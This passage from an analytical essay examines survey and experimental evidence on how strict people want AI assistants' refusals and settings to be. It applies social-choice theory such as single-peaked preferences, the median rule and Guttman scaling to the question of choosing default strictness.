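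PRISM's participants also rated replies lower when they contained more refusal language, by a modest 2.14 points per standard deviation, as mentioned in the section on hedging. Chen and colleagues found a smaller penalty, of 0.81 points, when participants later compared two replies from the same model. The penalty was also 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics than in those where participants could choose any topic. People may be more willing to accept an AI refusing to take sides on abortion than refusing to help with a letter. But refusal language here includes disclaimers such as "I do not have personal opinions", so the difference may reflect reactions to those more than to refusals.

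People seem to differ in how they react to this language. Chen and colleagues estimate that the penalty varies between people with a standard deviation of 3.43 points, which is larger than the average penalty. If individual reactions follow a bell curve, about 27% of participants tend to rate replies higher when they contain more of these phrases. However, a second method that makes fewer assumptions could not rule out that everyone reacts the same way. The search of participants' written comments detected complaints about refusal or evasion from only 3% of participants, far fewer than asked for longer answers.

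All of these studies treat refusals one at a time, but a strictness setting determines how many a person gets. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that explanations made people more satisfied when refusals were infrequent but not when they were frequent. If a fifth refusal annoys a user more than the first did, she can't judge a setting by rating each refusal on its own and adding up the ratings. Her preferences can still have a single peak. If each step up in strictness adds about the same number of refusals, each step adds more annoyance than the last, which favours a single peak.

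The refusals in that study resemble those an assistant gives when it is too unsure to answer. Participants may have preferred an answer to a refusal even when the answer was less reliable. As with hedging, users may therefore want fewer refusals than would be best for them, particularly on legal or medical questions, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

### What people want an AI to refuse

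When people describe how an AI should behave in general, more favour limits than oppose them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read the instructions that PRISM's participants wrote for an AI. About 11%, or 162 people, mentioned guardrails, meaning restrictions on what the AI will say or do. Of these, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and 11% had mixed feelings. The question did not ask about refusals directly, so the other 89% may well have had views they didn't write down. A second coder classified a tenth of the texts and agreed only moderately with the first, so these shares are approximate.

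More participants, about 21%, made the broader request for an AI that protects people from danger, for example by not helping terrorists or by warning users before showing violent content. Nobody asked for the opposite. People who want safety do not always want refusals, since a warning may be enough.

People who wanted guardrails presumably have an ideal strictness above zero, but we can't tell from their answers how far above. Those who called guardrails "censorship" probably have an ideal at or near zero. Either group could have single-peaked preferences, and nothing in the texts suggests that anyone liked both very loose and very strict limits but disliked the levels in between.

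The people with mixed feelings are more informative. Some complained that an AI had flagged their own fiction, and others hoped it would be "wise enough to detect users' true intent". They may accept the cut-off for refusals but object to the score that ranks requests by risk. If an assistant rates a crime novel as riskier than a real threat, no cut-off will suit a writer who wants help with the novel and a refusal of the threat. Her preference can easily have a valley, as it can with badly ordered hedges, because a middle setting would refuse the novel and help with the threat, which she may like less than a stricter or more lenient setting.

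Others asked to adjust the strictness themselves or to override a refusal after a warning. An override resembles topping up a public service with private purchases. If a user can dismiss any refusal with one click, a stricter setting only adds clicks. Her preference curve becomes flatter but can still have a single peak, and she has less reason to object to a strict default.

### Strict for others, lenient for oneself

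People penalise refusals in the ratings but ask for them in the written instructions. One person can do both without contradiction. When she rates a reply to her own request, she knows why she asked and probably trusts herself with the answer. When she writes rules for an AI that everyone will use, she also thinks of children, fraudsters and people in distress.

The invented numbers below show how her ideal point can depend on which question she has in mind, for a threshold setting with five levels. The second column is the value she gets from her own use. The third is the value she places on the effect on everyone else, including the harm that refusals prevent and the useful answers that other people lose.

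| Strictness | Her own requests | Everyone else's requests | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 3 | −3.5 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 4 | −6.5 | 8 | 1.5 |

She wants level 0 for herself, level 3 for everyone else and level 2 if one setting has to cover them all. Each of the three curves has a single peak. Votes on Chatbot Arena would mostly reflect the second column, while instructions for an AI that serves the public would be closer to the last. Wanting a stricter assistant for others than for herself is no more hypocritical than favouring speed limits while being annoyed by them.

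Studies of feedback rarely separate personal preferences from views of the public good. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that someone who picks the better of two responses can't indicate which of these she is expressing. They also found that participants occasionally acknowledged that what users want might differ from the "greater good", and often asked for content to be age-appropriate if children might see it.

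PRISM allows a partial check because the same people stated their priorities and rated replies. On average, they rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100. If they had wanted that safety to apply to their own conversations, those who valued it most should have minded refusals least. Chen and colleagues found a small difference in that direction, 0.4 points per standard deviation of stated importance, but it was not statistically reliable. We would expect this result if people think of safety mainly as protection for others, or if PRISM's conversations were mostly harmless, so that even cautious people saw no reason for a refusal.

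Concern for others could also produce two peaks. Suppose the woman believes that a determined criminal can piece together what he needs by asking milder questions unless the assistant is set to level 3 or higher. Levels 1 and 2 would then inconvenience honest users without preventing any harm. If the third column were 0, 0, 0, 9 and 8, her totals would be 0, −0.5, −1.5, 5.5 and 1.5, with the lowest at level 2. She would prefer no refusals to a few, and a fairly strict assistant to either. None of these studies asked people whether they see refusals this way.

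The difference matters when choosing a default with the median rule. A company's staff might give a median of 0 when asked "How strict should your assistant be?" and a median of 2 when asked "How strict should everyone's assistant be?" The rule protects against misreporting in both cases, but the company still has to decide which question to ask.

### How settled are these judgments?

An ideal strictness would be of little use if people came to approve of whatever an assistant had just done, and Zheng and colleagues suspect something like this happens. In their analysis of how ethically appropriate participants found each response, the type of response explained 21.9% of the variation, while the motive behind the request explained only 0.04%. They conclude that a model's behaviour shapes people's ethical judgments.

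The first figure doesn't support that conclusion. Participants were judging individual responses, so their ratings should depend on the response. Even someone with fixed views about what an assistant ought to refuse would rate a full answer and a flat refusal very differently.

The second figure makes motives look less important than they were, because it measures only the average effect of a harmful motive on ratings. When the motive is harmful, a person who cares about motives will rate refusals higher and full answers lower, and these two reactions can cancel out in the average. Adding up the coefficients of a more detailed regression by Zheng and colleagues shows that they roughly did. The table gives the appropriateness of each response in points relative to a full answer with a harmless motive.

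| Response | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.05 | −1.97 |
| Explained refusal | −1.92 | −1.28 |
| Redirection | −2.02 | −1.72 |
| Partial answer | −0.66 | −0.87 |
| Full answer | 0 | −0.31 |

When the motive was harmful, participants rated a flat refusal about 1.1 points higher and a full answer 0.3 points lower, which narrowed the gap between them from 3.05 points to 1.66. Half of all ratings were of full answers, so these changes nearly cancel, and the average effect of motive is 0.07 points. A better measure is whether the chatbot answered harmless requests and refused harmful ones. This explained 1.3% of the variation, over 30 times as much as the motive alone but still far less than the type of response.

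The same sums cast doubt on another of Zheng and colleagues' conclusions, that people with harmful motives react more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones. People rated all three open refusals higher when the motive was harmful, for both satisfaction and appropriateness. The regression's separate coefficients are misleading here because the response and the motive together determine whether the two match, so only sums of the coefficients can be interpreted.

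Even when playing someone with a harmful motive, participants on average found the full answer the most appropriate. This may be because the requests were mild. An explanation of how vaccines work, for example, gives little help to someone who wants to spread lies about them. Participants may also not have fully adopted their roles, and Zheng and colleagues had no way to check whether they did.

A researcher could test whether a model's behaviour shifts people's standards by asking them which of several requests an assistant should refuse, having them use a strict or lenient assistant for a while, and then asking again. Zheng and colleagues asked how far the chatbot should have complied, but only after participants had seen its response, and they used the answers mainly to predict other ratings. If using a strict assistant for a week made people want a stricter one, each person might still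 have a single peak at any given time, but a developer could move that peak by changing the default.

PRISM provides a little evidence about how much one person's reactions to refusals vary. A participant's response to refusal language varied about as much between her own conversations (standard deviation 0.13) as average responses varied between people (0.12 on the same scale). Her preferences could still be stable, because someone with a fixed cut-off for which requests should be refused would accept a refusal if the request was above it and resent one if the request was below it.

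## Does the strictness a person wants depend on the topic?

For many people it does. Surveys regularly find that more people would allow some kinds of content than others, and a large gap means that many individuals treat the topics differently. One global setting may still suit them. A person who wants an assistant to explain how medicines interact but refuse to explain how to build a bomb can get both from a single cut-off if the assistant scores the bomb request as riskier. It is harder to find out whether people's views on many topics follow one order of risk, because that requires each person's answers and most surveys publish only totals.

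### What people would let an AI produce

The broadest evidence comes from a survey that the think tank The Future of Free Speech (2025) conducted in 33 countries in October 2024. More than 52,000 people took part, according to a news report by Latham. The survey found no widespread support in any country for letting AI generate sensitive content such as insults to the national flag, material that offends minorities or religion, or deepfakes (realistic fakes) of politicians.

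Deepfakes of politicians had the least support, with no more than 38% approval in any country, according to *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an article the think tank's director wrote for FIRE, an American free-speech group. He adds that fewer than half in every country supported AI content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the flag. In the US, only 21.5% tolerated sensitive AI content such as political deepfakes, according to Reason's *Survey*.

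People are on average strictest about deepfakes, but we can't tell by how much from these upper limits. In a country where 37% accept deepfakes, the share that accepts AI insults to the flag could be 38% or 49%. Deepfakes also differ from the other content in more than topic, because they deceive people rather than just offend them. Someone who would forbid a fake video of a minister might accept an obvious cartoon of him.

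Zheng and colleagues asked about refusals more directly. At the end of their experiment, participants marked which of four types of request chatbots should refuse: triggers for offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, privacy violations and false information. They could mark several, and their tolerance varied by type of request.

These categories are broad, and their definitions focus on the worst cases. "False information", for example, covered requests for misinformation, often with the intent to mislead others. A participant who wanted chatbots to refuse such requests might still want an answer to "How do vaccines work?", which the experiment placed in the same category. Her mark shows that she wants chatbots to refuse the worst requests in the category, but not which milder ones she would also want refused. A yes or no also leaves out the distinction, common in PRISM, between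 what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request.

The category of a request explained only 0.5% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found individual responses. This doesn't settle whether the strictness they want depends on the topic either, because higher ratings for refusals and lower ones for full answers can cancel out in the average, as with harmful motives.

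OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's judgments with the company's rules, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each. A language model ranked the same responses according to the rules. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracies.

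These gaps don't necessarily mean that anyone wants a different strictness for each topic. A person might apply one standard of harm and find that OpenAI's rules are stricter than her standard on sexual content but match it elsewhere. The gaps on different topics could also come from different people. OpenAI points out that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without, for example, weighing erotica against children's safety. Some might have chosen a stricter response if they had considered everyone who uses the assistant.

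### How many people treat topics differently?

Survey totals can prove that some people want different strictness for different topics, even if the individual answers aren't published. Suppose 60% of people would let an assistant write jokes about politicians and 25% would let it write jokes about religion. At most 25% would allow both, so at least 35% would allow jokes about politicians but not about religion.

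In general, let a and b be the shares of people who would allow two kinds of content, with a the larger. People who allow both count towards a and b equally, and people who allow neither count towards neither, so

(share allowing only the first) − (share allowing only the second) = a − b.

At least a − b of the people therefore treat the two kinds differently.

Calculating these numbers from The Future of Free Speech's questions about AI would require exact shares for each kind of content. But the think tank also asked, without mentioning AI, what people should be free to say and publish, and Reason breaks down Americans' answers by presidential vote.

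| Share who would allow | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of the government | 89% | 89% |
| Statements supporting homosexual relationships | 83% | 78% |
| Statements offending one's religion | 74% | 80% |
| Statements offending minority groups | 54% | 76% |
| Media reports that might affect national security | 35% | 47% |

At least 35% of Harris voters and 13% of Trump voters would therefore allow criticism of the government but not statements that offend minorities. The gap is widest between criticism of the government and media reports that might affect national security, where at least 54% of Harris voters and 42% of Trump voters would allow the first but not the second.

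These figures don't apply directly to AI. The think tank's director told Latham that a majority of Americans would let people insult the flag, but far fewer would allow the same insult in AI-generated content. Countries also rank differently on AI. Pakistan ranks near the bottom for free speech in general, but NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds* reports that it was among the most permissive towards AI-generated speech.

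A more recent poll gives a lower bound on the share of people whose concern about AI rules depends on the topic. In January 2026, FIRE (2026) asked 1,000 Americans about laws restricting AI-generated content. It found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned that such laws could suppress criticism of elected officials, while 48% had little or no concern about their effect on comedians' parody. The two groups add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents belong to both. However, these people may not want stricter treatment of parody, since some might doubt that any law would affect it.

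Even when the gap between two topics is small, many people may treat them differently. In a survey about social media announced by the Technical University of Munich (2025), 14% of respondents thought threats should stay online so that users could respond to them, and 17% thought users should be allowed to post offensive content to criticise certain groups. The share who would allow one but not the other could be anywhere from 3%, if all of the 14% are among the 17%, to 31%, if nobody is in both groups.

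### One order, many cut-offs

The same totals can come from very different populations. The table shows three ways Harris voters' answers about criticising the government and offending minorities could overlap, all of which match the survey's 89% and 54%.

| Would allow | Everyone shares one order | Answers are unrelated | As many as possible treat them differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 54% | 48% | 43% |
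| Only criticism of the government | 35% | 41% | 46% |
| Only offending minorities | 0% | 6% | 11% |
| Neither | 11% | 5% | 0% |

In the first column, everyone who would allow offending minorities would also allow criticising the government. People agree on which of the two is easier to accept and differ only in how much they would allow. *Guttman scaling*, developed by the social scientist Louis Guttman in the 1940s, is a method for detecting this pattern in sets of yes-or-no questions. The questions form a perfect Guttman scale if they can be ordered so that each person says yes up to some point and no after it.

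The lower bound of 35% is the share who treat the topics differently in the first column. So even a very large gap between two totals is no evidence against a shared order. The evidence against it is the people who would allow only the less widely accepted content. If d is the share who treat the two topics differently, the share of these people is

(d − (a − b)) / 2.

In the second column, d is 47%, which gives 6%. A researcher can't work out d from the totals, but could get it by counting the respondents who gave different answers to the two questions.

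A threshold setting ranks requests in the same order for everyone who uses it. Suppose an assistant scores the risk of a joke about a minister at 1, an insult to the flag at 3, a joke about a minority at 5 and a deepfake of the minister at 8. A woman who wants to allow the first two and refuse the others treats topics differently, but a cut-off at 4 gives her what she wants. No cut-off works for a man who wants to allow the joke about the minority and refuse the insult to the flag. A cut-off at 4 gets both wrong, while one below 3 or above 5 gets one of them right.

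The man's answers are coherent. They fit his own order, but a threshold setting uses the order given by the assistant's score.

A strictness setting might serve people badly even if they formed a perfect Guttman scale, meaning that they all ranked requests in the same order and differed only in where they wanted refusals to start. This could happen if the assistant ranked requests differently, for example if it scored them by physical danger and so rated a question about combining two medicines as riskier than a deepfake of a politician, while users thought the deepfake was riskier.

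The test is harder to pass by chance when it covers more topics. With k yes-or-no questions, a person can give 2^k possible sets of answers, and only k + 1 of them fit a given order. For Zheng and colleagues' four categories, 5 of the 16 sets fit, so someone who answered by tossing a coin would pass 31% of the time.

Real populations fit one order more easily, because most people give the same answer to some of the questions. If each Harris voter's answers to the first four questions were unrelated to one another, 66% of these voters would still fit the order in the table. Most of those who fit would say yes to everything, or to everything except offending minorities. Finding that 70% of respondents fit one order would therefore be little evidence that they shared it. Some apparent exceptions will also be mistakes, as with valleys.

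Pew Research Center (2015) partly addressed this question by counting how many of eight civil liberties each person supported, among 32,349 people who answered all eight questions. Average scores ranged from 2.06 in Senegal to 5.73 in the United States. If everyone ranked the liberties in the same order, we could infer from a score of 4 which four a person supported, but otherwise two people with that score might not support any of the same ones.

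Pew reports an alpha of 0.73 for these scores. Alpha measures how strongly the answers to a set of questions go together, and for eight questions that vary about equally, 0.73 corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 is possible whether or not people share the same order. If everyone shares it, two questions to which 80% and 20% of people say yes have this correlation. Two questions to which half of people say yes also have it if 18.75% say yes only to the first and 18.75% say yes only to the second, so that about 19% of people break whichever order one chooses.

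### Do people agree on the order?

One test for a shared order needs only the totals for different groups. If everyone ranks content in the same order from easiest to hardest to accept, then of any two items, the easier one must get at least as many yeses as the other in every group, strict or lenient.

American voters come close to failing this test. Among Harris voters, 83% accept support for homosexual relationships and 74% accept offence to their religion. Among Trump voters the order is reversed, at 78% and 80%. With about 1,600 respondents per country on average, the sample probably contained only several hundred Trump voters, so chance could easily produce a two-point difference.

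Even so, I doubt that people share one order, though it is possible. Given the Harris voters' answers, a shared order would have to make statements supporting homosexual relationships easier to accept than statements that offend a person's religion. Trump voters accept the two about equally, so the roughly one in five of them who would forbid offence to their religion would have to be almost exactly the people who would forbid statements supporting homosexual relationships.

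The order can also change over time. NextShark reports that 43% of Americans aged 18 to 34 would allow insults to the flag, down from 71% in 2021. The Conversation reports that 47% would allow statements that offend minorities, and Reason reports that this share has fallen 12 points since 2021, which implies it was about 59%. Insults to the flag therefore went from 12 points more accepted than statements that offend minorities to 4 points less accepted. The 4-point gap is small enough to be chance, but the 16-point swing probably is not. A risk score that matched the typical order among young Americans in 2021 might have been a poor match three years later.

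Two groups can differ in which statements they would allow and still rank them in the same order of acceptability. Women in the 2024 survey were less willing than men to allow statements that offend religion or minorities, but more willing to allow statements that approve of homosexual relationships. Suppose 85% of women and 80% of men would allow the approving statements, while 50% of women and 60% of men would allow the offensive ones. Both groups could then rank the approving statements as more acceptable, with a larger share of women than men allowing only those.

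The Future of Free Speech's *Who cares about free speech* (2021) found that left-leaning people tended to be more tolerant of insults to national symbols and right-leaning people more tolerant of statements that offend minorities, particularly in Western countries. The two groups could still share an order. Their orders would differ only if left-leaning people accepted insults to national symbols more than statements that offend minorities, and right-leaning people did the reverse. The finding suggests comparing these groups when looking for people with different orders.

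Data on each person's answers would settle much of this, and some already exists. The Future of Free Speech asked the same people about several kinds of content, so a researcher with the raw data could count how many would allow each combination. OpenAI has published its participants' rankings. A researcher could arrange the four responses to each prompt from most to least permissive and check whether people who prefer permissive responses on sexual content also prefer them on politics. Few participants saw enough prompts to reveal an order of their own, but the data could show whether one order fits most of them.

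### One scale for every topic

Social media companies face a similar choice about what to remove, and people's views on that choice are also mostly about what others may post. In the Munich survey, 79% of respondents wanted platforms to remove incitements to violence, ranging from 63% in the US to 86% in Germany, Brazil and Slovakia. Respondents also placed their ideal platform on a scale from unlimited freedom of expression to freedom from hate and misinformation, and a majority in every country leaned towards the latter.

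This scale resembles a global setting, but a person's position on it is hard to interpret. Someone near the safer end might want strict moderation of everything. Or she might want very strict moderation of threats and none of political argument, and have chosen a point based on how much each matters to her. If a slider applied equally to all posts, that position would suit her in the first case but might not in the second.

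Some differences between topics have little average effect on how strict people want moderation to be. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues showed people in 10 countries a hateful post and varied which group it attacked. Support for intervention was widespread, and the target made little difference on average. People may therefore want similar strictness for different kinds of hate speech, but a different level for, say, criticism of a government. The averages could still hide individual differences if some people would protect one group but not another, and about as many would do the reverse.

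People may also want a different level of strictness in general than they want for specific topics. In a survey described in Good Authority's *What we learned about free speech in 2025*, 74% of US respondents called free speech a core value that should have priority, at least in the abstract. Respondents generally saw moderation as almost a last resort, but they were less hesitant about it when the researchers described specific cases of threatening speech. Similarly, an AI user who chose a lenient global setting on principle might find it too lenient after seeing which requests it allowed.

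## Does topic dependence rule out a single peak on a global setting?

Someone who wants an assistant to be relaxed about fiction and careful about medicine can still have a single peak on a global setting. The setting has only one value, so she has to judge each level by how well it serves all her requests together. The best level may lie between her ideals for the two topics, and she may like other levels steadily less the further they are from it. For a uniform-level setting, whether she instead has two peaks with a valley between them depends on how her losses grow as the level moves away from what a topic needs. For a threshold setting, it depends on the order in which the assistant ranks requests.

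### One level for every topic

Suppose a caution setting runs from 0 to 10 and applies the same level to every answer. A woman uses the assistant only for fiction, where her ideal level is 2, and medicine, where it is 8. As in the first section, let V(x) be the average value to her of answers at level x, weighted by how often she asks about each topic.

If her value curve for each topic is concave, V is concave too, because it is a weighted sum of concave curves. V then has one peak, or one flat stretch at the top. This is true however far apart her ideals are, whether they are 4 and 5 or 2 and 8.

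For example, let her loss on each request be the squared distance between the level and her ideal for that topic.

| Level | Loss on fiction | Loss on medicine | Average loss, equal use | Average loss, 80% fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 36 | 18 | 7.2 |
| 3.2 | 1.4 | 23.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 36 | 0 | 18 | 28.8 |

If she splits her use equally, she likes level 5 best, and if 80% of her use is fiction, she likes level 3.2 best. In general, with squared losses, the best level is the mean of her ideal levels, weighted by use, and the average loss at that level is their weighted variance.

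Her preferences over a global setting can have a single peak even when no level suits her well. With equal use, her favourite level is three steps too cautious for every story and three steps too lax for every medical question, so the mean squared error there is still 9. When one topic is rarer, her favourite level is further from her ideal for that topic. At 80% fiction, her favourite level is 3.2, which is 1.2 steps from her ideal for fiction and 4.8 from her ideal for medicine.

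A mistake about medicine may matter more to her than one in a story. Each topic's weight should then be its share of her requests multiplied by how much she minds a miss on it. If 80% of her requests are for fiction but she minds a miss on medicine four times as much, the two topics count equally and her peak moves back to 5. Seror fits curves of this kind to his French respondents, giving each person an ideal answer and an importance weight for each of the two policy questions. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the choices he predicts, and her peak likewise depends only on the ratio of her topic weights.

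The peak's location also depends on the shape of the losses. If her loss grows in proportion to the distance instead of its square, each step up between 2 and 8 adds as much loss on a fiction request as it removes on a medical one. With equal use, she is then indifferent between all levels from 2 to 8. If fiction makes up more than half of her requests, her peak is at exactly 2, and her medical requests have no influence on it.

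### If losses level off

Squared losses get steeper with distance, so the sixth step away from an ideal hurts more than the first. Real losses may level off instead, for instance because a user who finds an answer useless turns to another tool and no longer cares how bad it was. Her value for a topic with ideal p might then follow a bell curve,

v(x) = exp(−(x − p)² / 2s²),

which is 1 at the ideal, 0.61 at a distance of s and close to 0 far away. The width s measures how much deviation she tolerates.

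Two bell curves can add up to a curve with two peaks. Statisticians have long studied this because the same sum describes measurements from a population made up of two groups. If the two curves have equal weights and the same standard deviation s, their sum has one peak if and only if their centres are at most 2s apart. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (Améndola, Engström and Haase, 2017) traces this result to papers from 1953 and 1964.

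The slopes of the two curves cancel out at the point halfway between the ideals. A bell curve bends downwards within a distance s of its centre and upwards beyond it. If the halfway point is less than s from both ideals, both curves bend downwards there and their sum has a peak. If it is more than s away, both bend upwards and the sum has a valley. A peak at the halfway point must be the only one. Any other peak would have a mirror image on the opposite side, making three, and the sum of two bell curves on a line never has more than two peaks.

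The woman's ideals for the two topics are 6 apart, so under equal use her preference has one peak only if the width s is at least 3. With s = 2, levels 2 and 8 are each worth 0.51 to her and level 5 only 0.32, so her preference has a valley in the middle. With s = 4, level 2 is worth 0.66 and level 5 is worth 0.75, so the compromise is her favourite. Her ideals are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to tell how many peaks her preference has.

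Her tolerance may differ between topics. Améndola and colleagues show that any mix still has a single peak if the ideals are no further apart than twice the smaller width. If she accepts almost any level of caution in stories but is fussy about medicine, this guarantee therefore depends only on her width for medicine and the distance between her two ideals.

Adding a topic can reduce the number of peaks. A sum of k bell curves on a line has at most k peaks, but it can have fewer, because a topic whose ideal lies between two others raises the curve between their peaks. Suppose the woman with s = 2 also asks legal questions, for which her ideal is 5, and divides her requests equally among the three topics. Her curve now has one peak instead of two, and it rises steadily from 0.45 at level 2 to 0.55 at level 5.

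### When the mix of topics changes

A person's requests can shift from month to month while her tastes stay the same. With squared losses, her ideal point on a uniform-level setting then moves gradually. If fiction goes from 45% to 55% of her use, her peak moves from 5.3 to 4.7. With bell curves of width 2, the same change makes her favourite level jump from about 8 to about 2, because the peak near 2 becomes higher than the peak near 8.

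A changing mix can also remove a peak. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, by Ray and Lindsay, gives a formula for the exact range of shares that produces two peaks. With ideals of 2 and 8 and a width of 2, she has two peaks only when fiction makes up between 19% and 81% of her requests. Near the ends of this range, the second peak is tiny. At 80% fiction, her value rises by less than 0.001 from the valley at level 7 to the second peak at about 7.5, which is too little to notice.

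One might also want to know when a preference keeps its single peak under every possible mix. Quah and Strulovici answered a more general version of this question in 2012, in a theorem that Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) restate in *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing*. Between her two ideals, a small step up costs the woman some amount F(x) per fiction request and gains her some amount M(x) per medical request. If w is the share of fiction, the step is worth taking when w·F(x) is less than (1 − w)·M(x), or

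F(x) / M(x) < (1 − w) / w.

The right-hand side depends only on the mix, w. If the ratio on the left rises all the way from one ideal to the other, it can cross the right-hand side only once, so V rises up to that point and falls after it. This holds for any w, so no mix can produce a second peak. If the ratio falls anywhere between the two ideals, some mix will produce a valley in V. With more than two topics, the ratio must rise this way for every pair of topics.

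Squared losses pass because the ratio rises from 0.2 at level 3 to 1 at level 5 and 5 at level 7. Bell curves of width 2 fail because the ratio falls from 4.0 to 1 to 0.25 at the same levels. Concave curves always pass, since F never shrinks and M never grows as the level rises. Some curves that aren't concave also pass, including these bell curves when their width is at least 3. The test gives the same answer in any unit. For example, measuring length in doublings instead of words multiplies F and M by the same factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

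### Threshold settings

Let level k of a threshold setting mean that the assistant answers the k kinds of request with the lowest risk scores and refuses the rest, so that a higher level is more lenient. Let b₁ be the net value to a person of having the first kind answered rather than refused, b₂ that of the second, and so on, with common requests counting for more. The value of level k is then

V(k) = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_k.

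Each step up changes the total by the net value of the requests it releases, so the total rises when that value is positive and falls when it is negative. Ties aside, the preference is single-peaked exactly when no step with a positive value comes after a step with a negative one. If one does, the total falls and then rises again, so it has more than one peak.

The man from the previous section, who would allow a joke about a minority but refuse an insult to the flag, does not meet this condition. Suppose he values answers to the four requests in that example at +3, −1, +2 and −4, in the assistant's order.

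| Level | Newly answered request | Value of the step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | 0 |
| 1 | Joke about a minister | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | Insult to the flag | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | Joke about a minority | +2 | 4 |
| 4 | Deepfake of the minister | −4 | 0 |

He likes level 3 best but prefers level 1 to level 2, so he has two peaks. The woman from the same example wants the first two requests answered and the last two refused. If the steps are worth +3, +2, −1 and −4 to her, her totals are 0, 3, 5, 4 and 0, with a single peak at level 2. Both want different strictness for different topics, but only his order conflicts with the assistant's, which gives him a second peak.

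The mix of topics matters less here than for a uniform-level setting. If she asks for more jokes and fewer insults, her steps change in size but not in sign, so her peak stays at level 2. The man's favourite level can still change. If insults to the flag became three times as common, his second step would be worth −3, his totals for levels 0 to 4 would be 0, 3, 0, 2 and −2, and he would like level 1 best.

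A single step may release requests on several topics, and whether the step is a gain or a loss can then depend on the mix. The number of levels on the setting can therefore determine how many peaks a person has. Suppose a woman wants all her fiction requests answered and all her medical requests refused, and the two topics alternate when her requests are ranked by risk. On both topics, answering is worth less to her the riskier the request, so the eight steps from strictest to most permissive are worth +4, −1, +3, −2, +2, −3, +1 and −4.

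| Requests answered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Her preference has three valleys on a dial with all nine levels. If the dial offers only 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 answered requests, her totals are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0, which have a single peak. But the coarser dial leaves her worse off, because her highest possible total falls from 6 to 4.

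So topic dependence produces more than one peak on a fine enough threshold setting whenever requests a user wants answered alternate with requests she wants refused in the assistant's ranking. But the depth of each dip between peaks depends on the requests that cause it, and a coarser setting can average the dips out.

### How a second peak undermines the median rule

Suppose the man with totals of 0, 3, 2, 4 and 0 shares an assistant with two colleagues, and the three choose its level by the median rule. His colleagues report 1 and 2. If he truthfully reports 3, the median is level 2, which is worth 2 to him. If he reports 0, the median is level 1, which is worth 3 to him. The colleague who reported 2 then loses her favourite level, even though she and the other colleague reported honestly.

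Every two-peaked preference allows a lie like this in some situation. A person with such a preference has a valley level z between his favourite level and another level y that he prefers to z. If his two colleagues report y and z, he gets z by telling the truth but can get y by reporting it. Colleagues with single-peaked preferences still have no reason to lie, because the argument for honesty under the median rule depends only on a person's own preference.

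To exploit his second peak, the man needs to know what the others will report. If he knew only that one colleague reports 1, reporting 0 would be risky, because the other might report 3, and then the truth would have given him his favourite level. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, measures how much a voter must know before he can tell a lie that might help him and cannot hurt him. Under the median rule with an odd number n of people, he must know the reports of at least (n + 1)/2 others, which is both colleagues in a group of three and 51 of the other 100 in a group of 101.

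Yoshimura proves that no rule in a broad class requires people to know more before they can lie safely than the median rule does. Rules in this class use only people's reported favourites, treat everyone alike, select any level that everyone reports as their favourite, and never drop a winning level because somebody switched to it. However, the median is among the most manipulable rules in its family when researchers compare rules by which preferences could ever make a lie profitable. Many people could therefore gain from lying under the median rule, but few would know enough to do it safely.

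Adjusting the rule towards caution weakens this protection. In a version with fixed ballots, a liar needs to know one more report than the number of fixed ballots at the end of the scale with fewer of them. With five people, a liar needs to know three reports under the ordinary median but only two under the more cautious version from the first section, which has a single fixed ballot at the lenient end.

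Some lies require no knowledge of the other people's reports. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022), in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, call a profitable lie obvious if its best possible result is better than the best from telling the truth, or if its worst possible result is better than the worst from telling the truth. The ordinary median for three or more people has no obvious lies, because no one person can rule out any level. Suppose instead that the strictest report wins, which is the median rule with every fixed ballot at the strict end. A person who likes strictness 0 best, 2 second and 1 least risks getting 1 if she is honest, but she can guarantee 2 by reporting 2. Arribillaga and Bonifacio show that a median rule has no obvious lies exactly when its lowest fixed ballot is at the bottom level or one above it and its highest is at the top level or one below it.

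An operator could give the man's ranking a single peak by rearranging the levels, but this doesn't help if the rule itself does not use an order fixed in advance. Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011) prove in *Manipulation and Single‐Peakedness* that, under such a rule, an individual or a group can sometimes gain by misreporting even if all preferences have a single peak on some order, unless the rule is a dictatorship.

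### Which users probably have one peak?

Length is the setting most likely to meet the conditions. Suppose a woman has the unhurried reader's preferences for half of her requests and the hurried reader's for the other half. Her ideal lengths are then 450 and 200 words. Both curves are concave, so her preference over a global length has one peak, at 283 words. At that length she loses only 0.7 of a possible 14.0 units on the unhurried requests and 0.5 of 8.1 on the hurried ones. One setting therefore serves her nearly as well as two would, even though one ideal length is more than twice the other.

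Leaving for another tool can add a second peak even here. Suppose that when she is in a hurry, she leaves if an answer is worth less than 6.5 to her, which happens above about 369 words. Beyond that length, extra words no longer hurt her hurried requests but still help the unhurried ones. Her average value therefore falls from its main peak of 10.47 at 283 words to 10.19 at 369, then rises to 10.26 at 450. Only a very careful experiment would detect a dip of 0.07 units, and a user choosing a length would lose almost nothing by overlooking it.

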